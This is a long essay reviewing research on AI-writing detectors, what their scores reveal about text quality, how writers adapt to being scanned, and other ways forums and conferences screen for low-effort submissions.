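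The AI books' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and by then they made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25. One sold more than 80,000 copies. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues also checked the bestsellers for rare phrases that appear in only a handful of existing books. The AI-heavy bestsellers contained more of these phrases than the others did, and the better-selling AI-heavy ones contained the most. A reader who values originality might therefore rank them lower than their sales suggest.

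*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a broader study that ran detection on more than 50,000 Amazon ebooks, also found that detected text did worse. Books with detected AI text had about 61% fewer reader ratings, used as a stand-in for sales, after adjusting for category and month of release. Their average star rating was also 0.2 lower.

Reimers and Waldfogel then looked at authors with several books, and again, much of the gap came from differences in who used AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors who were already active. Authors whose earlier books had sold badly were also more likely to use it. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the AI books were still less popular, but the gap was only 35% to 40% of its original size.

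The gap has also narrowed. In the categories Reimers and Waldfogel used to compare authors, AI books got 89% fewer ratings than others in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute individual authors' improvement mainly to better AI models, since authors who had published more AI books did not do significantly better with the next one.

Their paper's title has also changed, with "Usage" replacing "Quality" in the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. "Usage" is a fairer description of what sales and ratings measure. A dull thriller with a good cover may outsell an excellent but little-known one, and AI makes it cheap to publish many dull thrillers. The May 2026 version estimates that AI books still raised the total benefit to buyers by about 7% in 2025, when they made up more than half of new releases.

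### Engagement on LinkedIn

On social media, the gap reverses. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, November 2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words with an open version of Pangram's EditLens, then compared posts by the same person. Each 0.1 increase in AI score went with about 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post had 66 reactions and five comments, so the increase is roughly one extra reaction or comment.

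People who increased their use of AI between the first and second halves of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those who cut back lost 6.4%.

AI-heavy posts were longer and contained fewer links, and both features go with more engagement on LinkedIn. They also more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. These and other features of the posts' form, such as emoji and hashtags, accounted for 92% of the association between AI score and engagement. When Wu and colleagues held them constant, a higher score went with slightly more comments but no more engagement overall.

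Engagement is a poor measure of a post's worth. One post in the data promised a secret about making money and told readers to comment "TRUST" to receive it. Requests like this were rare, but a post with one got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts. These commenters wanted the secret, and may have thought poorly of it once they received it. Wu and colleagues also distinguish engagement from worth, and suggest that AI could be helping individual authors while making the site worse for everybody.

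The scores are also unreliable. The team ran the detector on about 109,000 LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It put 6.6% of them in its highest category, AI-generated, and gave the full set an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent posts. The detector is responding to something in ordinary LinkedIn writing besides AI, so some of the 1.5% may reflect a polished corporate style that predates ChatGPT.

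### When the label lowers the rating

Votes on reviews are closer to a judgement of quality, because the sites ask readers whether a review was useful. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, collected reviews of San Francisco restaurants on Yelp and of camera equipment on Amazon, up to autumn 2023. Reviews that the detector ZeroGPT classed as AI-written got fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by about a seventh of a standard deviation on each site. On Yelp, the difference disappeared for reviewers with the site's "Elite" badge.

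Knight and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether readers were reacting to the text or to their suspicions about who wrote it. Some participants read reviews by people and others read reviews by ChatGPT. Within each group, some were told the truth about who wrote the reviews and some were told the opposite. Participants gave lower marks to reviews they thought ChatGPT had written, whoever the real author was. When they thought a person had written a review, they rated ChatGPT's work as highly as a person's.

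In a second experiment, the penalty for AI largely vanished when participants also heard that the review came from a verified visit to the restaurant. The penalty had come from their worry that nobody had eaten the meal, which is the concern behind the testimony argument.

In a third experiment, participants rated 50 real reviews from the two sites without being told their origin. They gave lower ratings to the reviews that the detector had flagged, mostly when they themselves suspected that AI had written them.

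Studies have found the same effect of labels on other kinds of work. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, describes 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who had already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they thought an AI had made them. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them.

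Labelling posts as AI-written can therefore create the difference in votes that makes them look worse. Suppose a forum has 200 equally good posts and labels 100 of them as AI-written, and readers give the labelled posts a fifth fewer votes. Anyone who later compared the votes would conclude that AI posts were a fifth worse. For this reason, votes on the EA Forum since its labels began, or subscriptions on Substack since readers could scan posts, can't give clean evidence about quality.

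The conference and journal results are less exposed to the problem, because nobody showed the reviewers a score. Emi could only analyse ICLR's reviews after the reviewers had written them. But reviewers who recognise a chatbot's phrasing will suspect that AI wrote the paper, and that suspicion may explain some of the gap.

Not every such penalty is a bias, though, because the value of some texts, such as memoirs, depends on who wrote them.

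### Suspicion in book reviews

Readers also use "AI-generated" to mean "bad". Dibia studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. About 4% suggested that an AI had written the book. The figure was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books, the next-highest category.

Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were more common in reviews that called a book AI-written than in other critical reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers, and sometimes several of them found such evidence in the same book. Others used the label as shorthand for formulaic writing, with no real claim about who wrote it.

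Dibia didn't test whether any of the books contained AI text, so the study measures only what readers suspect. It also looked only at unhappy customers, and a language model scored their reviews. But it shows why readers' accusations are poor evidence that AI text is bad. If people call a book AI-generated because they find it shallow, the books they accuse will be shallow whoever wrote them. Star ratings can also hide these complaints. Half of the critical reviews of the book with the most accusations said it was AI-generated, yet it still had 4.1 stars.

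### The disputed prize stories

Literary prizes would be a natural test of whether detected text is worse, because expert judges pick the winners without a detector's help. But the 2026 cases can't be used this way, because nobody has settled whether AI wrote the stories. Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the Caine Prize winner, as AI-generated, but its author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, denies using AI to write it.

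Readers disagreed about the quality of "The Blue Fighter" as much as about its origin. Vauhini Vara wrote that it "has all the personality of a chatbot", according to The Week, while the judges thought it the best entry of the year. The story has a very high AI score. If the flag is right, expert readers gave a major prize to AI writing, but if Kundizeza is right, the story isn't evidence about the quality of AI writing.

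### Kind of text, kind of judge, and date

Setting the disputed cases aside, the main results are:

| Text | Judge | When people wrote or published it | How detected AI text did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference papers | Expert reviewers | 2023 to 2025 | About one point lower out of 10 |
| Management papers | Editors and reviewers | Late 2022 to early 2026 | 3% invited to revise, compared with 12% |
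| Literary passages from prompted models | Trained writers | 2024 models | Chosen 27% of the time |
| The same passages | General readers | 2024 models | Chosen 57% of the time |
| Self-published novels | Buyers | 2023 to 2026 | About half the sales per book |
| Restaurant reviews | Other users | 2022 to 2023 | Slightly fewer "useful" votes |
| LinkedIn posts | Other users | 2025 to 2026 | Slightly more reactions and comments |

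In all of these studies, close readers with training in a field gave detected text lower marks, except where fine-tuning had removed the chatbot style and the detector mostly missed the text. General readers who judged passages blind had no preference or slightly favoured detected text. Buyers avoided AI books on average, though less each year. They were choosing between whole books that also differed in author, cover and price.

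These studies mostly describe older models than the ones people use now. The results for novels suggest that the gap is closing, at least in popularity. The *Organization Science* figures pool more than three years of submissions, so they can't show whether the papers of early 2026 did better than those of 2023. Readers are changing too. Dibia cites research showing that most people barely beat chance at recognising AI text, but that people who use chatbots every day for writing are very good at it. As more readers become familiar with the style, more may come to dislike it, as the trained writers did.

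The table includes no forum posts. People read LessWrong and the EA Forum to weigh arguments, so posts there are more like research papers than LinkedIn updates, and the journal and conference results are probably the best available guide. Based on those results, a very high score on a newcomer's post is a fair reason to expect a worse post. A moderator can learn little from a moderate score, or from a high score on a post by someone whose work they already know.

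## What happens when writers know they are being scanned

The studies that compare text flagged by detectors with other text mostly cover people who had little reason to expect a scan. Editors, forums and readers now use detectors openly, which gives writers a reason to change their behaviour, so a score may no longer indicate what it did in those studies.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank of England, where he worked, had found a steady relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held. The relationship broke down when the Bank began relying on it to control the money supply. Goodhart's law is the generalisation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a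 good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

Forum posts with very high AI scores are usually poor. Moderators hope that a filter will lead authors to put more thought into their posts, but authors can also get through by changing only the wording, since a detector analyses nothing else. How useful the score remains depends on which authors do that.

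### People who do their own writing

Some writers now revise prose they wrote without AI to avoid being flagged by detectors. The Week reports that Alex Kirshner, who writes for Slate, runs each piece through Pangram before publishing it and has rewritten sentences "in hopes of satisfying this new integrity god".

In *What the AI inquisition means for writers*, Hogan (2026) describes a clearer loss. An editor at a website where Hogan had written for several years said a detector had classed 20% of an essay as AI, and asked for a rewrite. Hogan, who doesn't use AI for writing, lowered the score by making the prose sloppier. This moved the essay further from the house style the site was paying for and, Hogan thinks, quite possibly made it worse.

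Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, told Johnston that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote unaided. She now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, and misses the em dash she learned to use in journalism school. These changes may be unnecessary, because detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, according to Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, so one dash or one word needn't lead to a flag. But a writer who gets a score with no explanation can only guess which habits to drop.

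In the essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, the author scanned their own work with GPTZero, whose maker also sold a service to "humanize" it. The humanized version scored "100% human", but it lost the parallel phrasing that the author had worked to keep, and its clipped phrases blurred the meaning.

Nobody has measured how common the experience of these four professional writers is, but error rates miss this kind of harm. Hogan's essay passed in the end, so a count of false positives among published essays would leave it out. A writer who checks every piece in advance loses time even if the detector never flags one.

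### Careful users of AI

A writer who verifies every line of a model-drafted post can reword it until it passes the detector, stop using the model, or publish elsewhere.

Sincere revision can leave much of a model's wording in place. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people edited a model's drafts into their own style, without trying to beat a detector. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom changed the words that readers associate with AI, perhaps because the dash is better known as a sign of AI writing. This suggests that revised text can still be detectable.

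Researchers seem to avoid words known as signs of ChatGPT while continuing to use it. For *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in about 1.3 million abstracts on the preprint site arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" became rarer from April 2024, soon after other researchers had publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common. Another team attributed the fall to a new OpenAI model released that May. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for that, and think researchers kept using chatbots but removed the notorious words, which doesn't mean they checked their claims any better.

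The evidence on whether writers stop using AI or leave comes from one university course. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* reports an instructor's scans of about 50 student reading responses per term. In autumn 2025 Pangram classed 42% as AI or mixed. The next spring the instructor scanned every response, told the students so, gave zeros for AI-written work and asked for version histories. The share fell to 6%. The instructor doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. The drop from spring 2025 was smaller, from 18% to 6%, or from nine flagged responses to three.

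An unprecedented number of students dropped the instructor's courses in the first week, after hearing the policy. Some had presumably planned to use a chatbot, but others may have disliked the surveillance. A forum that filters posts with a detector could lose authors in the same way, and its moderators would never know which of them had been careful writers.

### Careless users and rewriting services

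People who want to avoid work have little reason to revise, and most of them don't seem to. NeurIPS required position paper authors to attest that people had written the papers, yet 28% of the papers scored 100% on an AI detector. Epoch AI found that detectors catch almost all unrevised AI text.

Writers can pay for rewriting services, often called humanizers, that reword generated text so that detectors will class it as human. According to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), large and small companies use social media to promote tools that help students get past teachers and detectors.

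Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested whether detectors can tell honest authors from dishonest ones, before and after a rewriting service processes the text. They took 642 published abstracts from four fields and had a model improve the prose, as an author might before submitting. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model also wrote new abstracts from the full articles. After a rewriting service had processed the machine-edited and machine-written versions, each detector flagged about 4% or fewer.

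An author who openly has a model polish a paragraph may therefore run a far higher risk of being flagged than one who generates it and pays to hide that. The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because Karr and colleagues asked for more rewriting than a proofread involves. They also didn't check whether the service preserved the text's meaning.

Pangram did much better in other tests against rewriting tools. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that it stayed accurate on text these tools had rewritten, though its rivals did less well. The company claims more than 90% accuracy on every such tool it has tried. Karr and colleagues used one rewriting service and an older version of Pangram, and either could have changed since.

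Results like these will probably keep changing, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) explains why. A detector stays fixed until its developer retrains it, while anyone who wants to evade it can start adjusting their text at once and continue until it passes. The developer then has to collect examples of the new trick before retraining, and by then evaders may have moved on.

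Writers who evade detectors lose some of their advantage after publication, though, because the text stays the same while detectors improve. Freddie deBoer's essay was about a year old when a reader scanned it. Spammers with new accounts don't have to worry about future detectors the way established authors who hide AI use do.

Running text through a rewriting service adds no thought to it and may make it read worse. Pangram gives the example of "cutting corners" becoming "snipping edges".

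### Warning writers about a detector

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether a warning alone changes how people write. Twenty-one people, mostly from Tabach's own network, wrote opinion pieces for and against remote work and could use a chatbot. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing and that the study would record the score, and the other nine saw no notice. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had access to a chatbot.

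Across 1,999 pairs, the judges picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. About half of that small effect came from one warned writer who never used the chatbot. The judges picked that writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the figure is about 52%. Tabach acknowledges that the study's test of statistical significance treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces of writing. With so few writers, two or three unusually lively ones could produce the whole gap.

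Warned writers spent nearly two minutes longer on each piece at the median and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. But most people in both groups submitted something close to a copy of one of its replies. On a scale where 1 is an exact copy, the median was 0.98 for unwarned writers and 0.95 for warned ones. Sentence length, vocabulary and use of contractions also hardly differed between the groups.

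The experiment is weak evidence that a warning makes writing seem slightly more human, and no evidence that it makes writing better. Tabach reports no detector scores, so we can't tell whether the warned writers' text would have been more likely to pass a scan.

The warning also carried no penalty. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive year groups after their school introduced detection software and penalties. In another, at the University of Botswana, warning students about such software reduced plagiarism only from 20.5% to 16.2%. A forum that rejects posts might therefore see a bigger change than Tabach did. But writers who hear about an AI detector may not know what to change, whereas students who hear about plagiarism software know to stop copying.

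### Two predictions about the flag

These responses support opposite predictions. A flag could become a better sign of carelessness, because careful people will revise until their posts pass and detectors will catch only unread text. Or it could become a worse sign, because evasion takes little effort and no thought, while detectors flag honest people who have a model tidy their prose.

Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless people on a forum each have a model write a post. The detector flags 99% of unedited model text and 4% of text from a rewriting service. When the careful authors revise in response to the filter, it flags 30 of their 100 posts.

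| Who adapts | Careful authors flagged | Careless authors flagged | Share of flagged posts by careless authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Careful authors revise | 30 | 99 | 77% |
| Half the careless authors buy rewriting | 99 | 52 | 34% |
| Both | 30 | 52 | 63% |

As long as the careful authors revise, a flag remains evidence of carelessness until about 73% of the careless authors buy rewriting. If the careful authors don't revise, a flag becomes evidence of care as soon as any careless author buys rewriting.

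A flag can also become a better sign of carelessness while the filter stops fewer careless posts. In the last row, careless authors wrote a larger share of the flagged posts than they did before anyone adapted. But 48 of their posts now pass, up from one, and these make up about 41% of everything that passes. Moderators in that position could trust a flag more, but they would have many more careless posts to find by other means.

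Which row a site resembles probably depends on the penalty for being flagged. A careless person who only wants to post something has little reason to pay for rewriting to avoid a label, and the behaviour of Tabach's warned writers suggests that most won't bother. A student facing a zero, a novelist with a contract or a spammer with products to sell has much more reason. I expect flags to remain useful on discussion forums for some time, and to become less useful first where the penalties are highest. This is a guess based on motives, because nobody has measured the share of careless writers who use rewriting services.

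### What watermarks would change

A watermark, a hidden pattern that a company can build into its model's word choice, would remove most of the pressure on people who do their own writing to change their style. Their text matches the pattern only by chance, however formal it is, so Hogan could have kept the house style and McGraw could have kept her em dashes.

A watermark would help careful users of AI much less. If one author verified a long draft and reworded half of it, and another pasted the draft unread, both texts would still carry the mark. Revision would no longer separate the two authors, and the forum in the table would move back towards its first row, where half the flagged posts come from careful people. A watermark is better evidence of machine origin than a style-based score, but it is worse evidence of carelessness because it remains after revision.

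People determined to hide AI use could still do so, since text can lose a watermark too and not every model adds one.

### Whether people are starting to write like machines

The meaning of a detector's score could also change if people pick up the style of the chatbots they read, even without trying to evade detection. Kirshner worries about having begun to "internalize" how a chatbot thinks.

It's hard to tell from written text whether people's own word choice is changing, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied speech. They compared 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. "Surpass"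 and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" became rarer. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. The words may have been spreading anyway, and people who talk about technology for a living probably read more chatbot text than most people do.

Studies of writing find larger changes but can't tell whether writers are imitating AI or using it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, to almost one in five in 2025. The author warns against treating the dash as a sign that a machine wrote any particular paper. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that abstracts now carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces further, so direct use of AI could account for the change.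 The study didn't look at whether exposure to AI writing alone has an effect.

Human writing also changes without AI. Ren and colleagues used abstracts from 2010 to train a tool that estimates the share of AI text, then ran it on abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The tool wrongly attributed 15.1% of the sentences to a language model because the style of human abstracts had changed in those ten years.

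That matters for detectors' low error rates, because nearly all the tests behind them use human writing from before ChatGPT. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of those from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Much of the increase is probably AI use, but some could come from people whose own prose has become more like AI writing, and the researchers could not tell the two apart. If human style has drifted in this way, the actual false positive rate for a post written in 2026 is higher than the published one.

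Finding out would take recent text that people certainly wrote themselves. Ren and colleagues suggest this may mean paying writers and finding a way to make sure they don't use a model. Those writers would know somebody was checking and might write differently because of it.

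## Other ways to screen for quality

Moderators who agree that AI-writing detectors are a crude filter may still keep them if nothing else works. The alternatives differ mainly in whether software, paid editors, volunteers or authors do the extra work.

### Measuring slop directly

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. They sorted the answers into seven faults:

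- Too little information for the length, or information that has nothing to do with the task
- Factual errors, or a biased presentation
- Repetitive or formulaic structure, poor coherence, or the wrong tone

Three professional copy-editors reviewed news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. They marked each text as slop or not, then highlighted the faulty passages and named the faults.

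The editors largely agreed about where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages they highlighted overlapped with the other editor's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. This measure can understate agreement when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure designed for such cases gave no more than 0.21. They agreed more on news articles alone.

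Editors were more likely to call a text slop when they highlighted more faults in it. They seem to have noticed much the same problems but differed in how many they would tolerate. So a moderator would do better to ask reviewers what is wrong with a post than to ask whether it is slop.

However, this took 10 to 15 minutes for a news article of about 870 words, three or four times as long as reading it. At the editors' rates of $35 to $45 an hour, that comes to $6 to $11 an article.

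Shaib and colleagues also tried to detect slop automatically. Given a pair of texts, only one of which was slop, their best formula, which used sentence structure, picked the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models did worse, even with the editors' full instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled only 8% of the texts slop and caught about one in eight of the texts the editors had labeled slop. The editors agreed with 38% of its slop labels, barely more than if it had picked texts at random. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini missed even more slop.

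GPT-5 looked better when the researchers asked about one fault at a time, but it matched the editors' choices about as well as picking four fifths of the news articles at random would have. It found something wrong with 80% of the articles and the editors with 82%, so even random choices would have agreed with the editors on most articles.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the three editors disagreed with one another about the verdict, so no program could match all of them.

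Another approach is to examine how a text is organised. Madler trained a classifier on 176 features of company blog posts, such as the order of their points and the kind of evidence they offer, but not their style. It separated human posts from AI ones with an F1 score of 0.97, and still scored 0.96 after models had reworded the AI posts. That makes it much harder to fool by rewording than a detector that relies on word choice. But Madler trained it to recognise who wrote a post, so it doesn't measure quality.

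### Language models as judges of merit

Models may be better at ranking texts than at giving verdicts on them. In *I’ve Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear tested this on entries to an essay contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers had rated them. Two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus, read 57 of the essays in pairs for comparison and scored each out of ten. Every essay appeared in ten pairs, five times first and five times second, because the order had strongly affected the model's choice in an earlier trial.

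The two models' average ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The 57 essays included five of the contest's finalists. The models ranked four of them in their top five and the other, an essay on clinical trials, 19th. Haiku alone cost 5 to 10 cents an essay, and both models together cost about 50 cents. A forum with 1,000 posts a month could rank them all with both models for about $500, less than it would pay copy-editors for 100 articles.

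This looks far better than the slop results, probably in part because the models had an easier target. Each essay's rating was an average from about 32 readers, which cancels out much of the difference in individual taste. Shaib and colleagues instead compared models with three editors who disagreed. philosophybear makes a similar point about automated essay marking, which usually involves scoring each essay separately to match a single marker.

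In a second test, philosophybear asked Opus to predict how the blog's readers would vote. The correlation rose to 0.82, which philosophybear estimates is about as good as averaging the ratings of eight randomly chosen readers.

But the sample was small and included none of the winners, and only a rough position was known for nearly half the essays. A software fault garbled or cut short 14 essays, which the models had to score again. The contest ended before the test, so the models could have seen the results in training, though philosophybear thinks this unlikely.

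The test also measured popularity, and philosophybear warns that "the crowd frankly has atrocious taste sometimes". A model's mistakes also aren't random, so an essay it misjudged would do badly on every site that relied on it. For this reason, philosophybear wants model rankings to be only one of several ways for readers to find good writing.

The contest's entrants were trying to please human readers, but forum authors who knew that a model would rank their posts could run the same model themselves and revise until the score rose. This would improve some posts, but some authors would only learn what the model scores highly. Model judges may also be too lenient, since ICLR reviewers who used AI were easier on weak papers.

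Models are safer as advisers to authors than as judges of submissions. For its 2026 conference, STOC, a leading venue in theoretical computer science, let authors have their mathematics checked by a tool built on Google's Gemini. Only the authors and the scheme's organisers saw the report, so the model could help authors fix a proof without influencing the committee's decision.

### Checking for definite faults

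Some signs of carelessness are easy to confirm, such as references to publications that don't exist. ICLR, the AI conference, looked for these in the papers submitted for 2026.

To find invented references, ICLR used a program that extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore looked at each flagged reference first, and the conference's organisers then checked it by hand. At least three people examined every flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed invented references without review, and their authors could appeal. ICLR doesn't say how many papers it rejected for invented references, but it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without review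 for rule violations of all kinds.

Unlike an author whom a detector has flagged, an author wrongly accused of inventing a reference can settle the matter by producing the publication.

Checking references also gives authors a better incentive than a detector does. Authors can get past a detector by rewording a text without improving it, but to pass a reference check they have to make sure their sources exist, which is part of what readers want from them. However, they could use software to replace each invented reference with a real but irrelevant one.

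The preprint site arXiv also looks for evidence that authors haven't read their own papers. One example is a table of made-up data with a note to "fill in with the real numbers from your experiments". If a moderator finds such evidence and a more senior one confirms it, the author gets a one-year ban, according to The Next Web. After the ban, arXiv accepts the author's papers only if a journal has accepted them first.

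These checks miss most poor writing, because a dull paper can cite real sources and contain no leftover notes. They also work only if someone acts on the results. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three requests in two months to review papers that Munger thought were largely or substantially AI-generated. The journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger reported this to the editors, who replied that they would do nothing, but that Munger could mention it in the review.

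### Raising the author's costs

If low-effort content spreads because it takes little time to produce, a site can ask authors for something that still takes time. The STOC conference is trying this for 2027.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared being swamped, because submissions to two similar conferences had risen by 50% and 66% in a year. They also worried that authors would be unable to answer basic questions after their talks. They let everyone, including reviewers, use language models, but limited each author to five papers, put the papers online under the authors' names, and required a video for each paper.

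A limit on submissions makes authors choose among their papers. Under a limit of five, someone with 12 papers has to drop the weakest seven, but someone with one empty paper can still submit it. Soon after the deadline, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual 800 and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had expected. There might have been many more without the limit. Even so, there were about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members.

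arXiv's limit also did little to shrink its queue. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they led to almost 9,000 support requests. From October it allowed each person to submit two papers a month, as a stopgap. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 papers for October. October has one more day than September, so the daily number hardly changed. The limit may have slowed the growth, but it didn't reverse it.

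STOC's video requirement is more promising because it takes more work for careless authors than for careful ones. A researcher who understands a proof can explain it on camera in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn it first. Researchers who fully understand a paper that a model wrote for them should also do well, and this is the case that detectors handle worst.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* requires a video of an author presenting the work, which should last 20 to 30 minutes. Authors can use AI to prepare the video but not to present it. Production quality doesn't matter, and a paper without a video is treated as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch any of the 1,665 videos, which would take nearly 700 hours in total. They can watch one when they doubt that the authors understand the paper, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

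That last rule could hurt good mathematicians who speak badly or are uncomfortable in English. It may also miss people who read out a model-written script, since viewers can't question the speaker in a recording. A half-hour video is too much to ask of someone posting 1,500 words on a forum.

A forum could record how long its authors spend writing, as a critic of LessWrong's 2026 rules suggested. A log of the draft would show whether an author pasted in 1,500 words at once or typed them over two hours. But it wouldn't record work done elsewhere. An author who read six papers, made notes by hand and pasted in a post drafted in another program would leave the same log as someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer. The log would also show no activity while an author checked a claim in another window.

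Logs are also easy to fake. Someone typing 40 words a minute could copy out a chatbot's 1,500 words in about 38 minutes, longer than the half hour LessWrong's old guideline asked for. Drafting records are more useful as a defence, when an author can explain the gaps. NeurIPS, for example, asked for version histories from authors whose papers had scored between 80% and 90%.

### Reputation and human moderators

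A site can also rely on what it knows about an author. For 2027, CVPR, a large computer vision conference, lets each person submit up to 25 papers, but only one of those can lack an author with a publication record at certain conferences and journals (CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines*). This lets unknown researchers submit a paper but stops them from flooding the conference. They could get around the limit by adding an experienced co-author, though that person would be putting their name to the paper.

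STOC's decision to publish every submission with its authors' names also relies on reputation. It deters people who expect to be in the field for years, but has little effect on someone with a new account and no plan to return.

SocArXiv, where social scientists post papers before peer review, relies on its moderators. Philip Cohen, its director, writes that they insist on human judgement, "will not defer to automated systems" and don't want a technological arms race with the people who run the machines. The site's *AI Policy* (2026) adds that language models will probably train on any fixed rules and then produce papers that comply.

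SocArXiv's moderators look for faults such as grand theories with fanciful equations, untestable claims, and long descriptions of methods with no results. They can judge these without knowing who wrote a paper. But the policy also bans using model-written text verbatim, and lists short sections and bullet points as warning signs. When a paper needs a closer look, moderators can put it on hold and move on to papers that "look more human-generated". This also filters papers by origin, but moderators do it by eye, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong. Most people barely beat chance at recognising AI text, though SocArXiv's moderators see a lot of it and are probably better.

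Human moderation often depends on unpaid volunteers. Gilbert (2026), a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, describes the work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Gilbert calls keeping out AI text "as grueling as it is fraught", but credits moderators with part of the difference between Reddit (around 5% AI text) and LinkedIn (up to 40%). Moderators probably do help, but people also use LinkedIn to promote themselves professionally, which gives them a reason to post often and to use a chatbot. In November 2025, SocArXiv's moderators were under so much pressure that the site stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months.

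### How the methods compare

| Method | Who does the extra work | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin filter | Software | Machine wording | Can't separate careful from careless use of AI |
| Marking faults by hand | Paid editors | Padding, errors, irrelevance | $6 to $11 an article |
| Ranking by language models | Software | Text that readers would like less | Authors can learn what the model likes |
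| Reference checks | Software, then several people | Invented sources | Misses empty text with real sources |
| Limits on submissions | Authors | Mass submission | Doesn't stop a single poor text |
| Author videos | Authors | Authors who can't explain their work | Too much to ask for a short post |
| Editing records | Authors | Text pasted in whole | Misses work done elsewhere, easy to fake |
| Human moderators | Volunteers | Most kinds of poor text | Wears out the volunteers |

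None of these methods replaces a detector for the same effort. The ones that come closest to measuring quality take more human time, except for model rankings, which nobody has shown to work on a forum's new posts. A detector is quick enough to run on everything, so the practical question is what should happen after it flags a text.

### Using a detector to decide what people check

ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews for its 2026 conference and told an area chair about a review only when both classed it as entirely AI-generated. The chair then weighed this when deciding whether the review was poor, much as chairs already did with very short reviews. Reviewers with several poor reviews lose their place in the reviewer pool. ICLR says it chose this approach because it didn't want to punish people who had used a model for the writing but whose judgements were sound.

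Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives, but a formal style that confuses one detector may well confuse the other. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews and their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000. The rate would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes.

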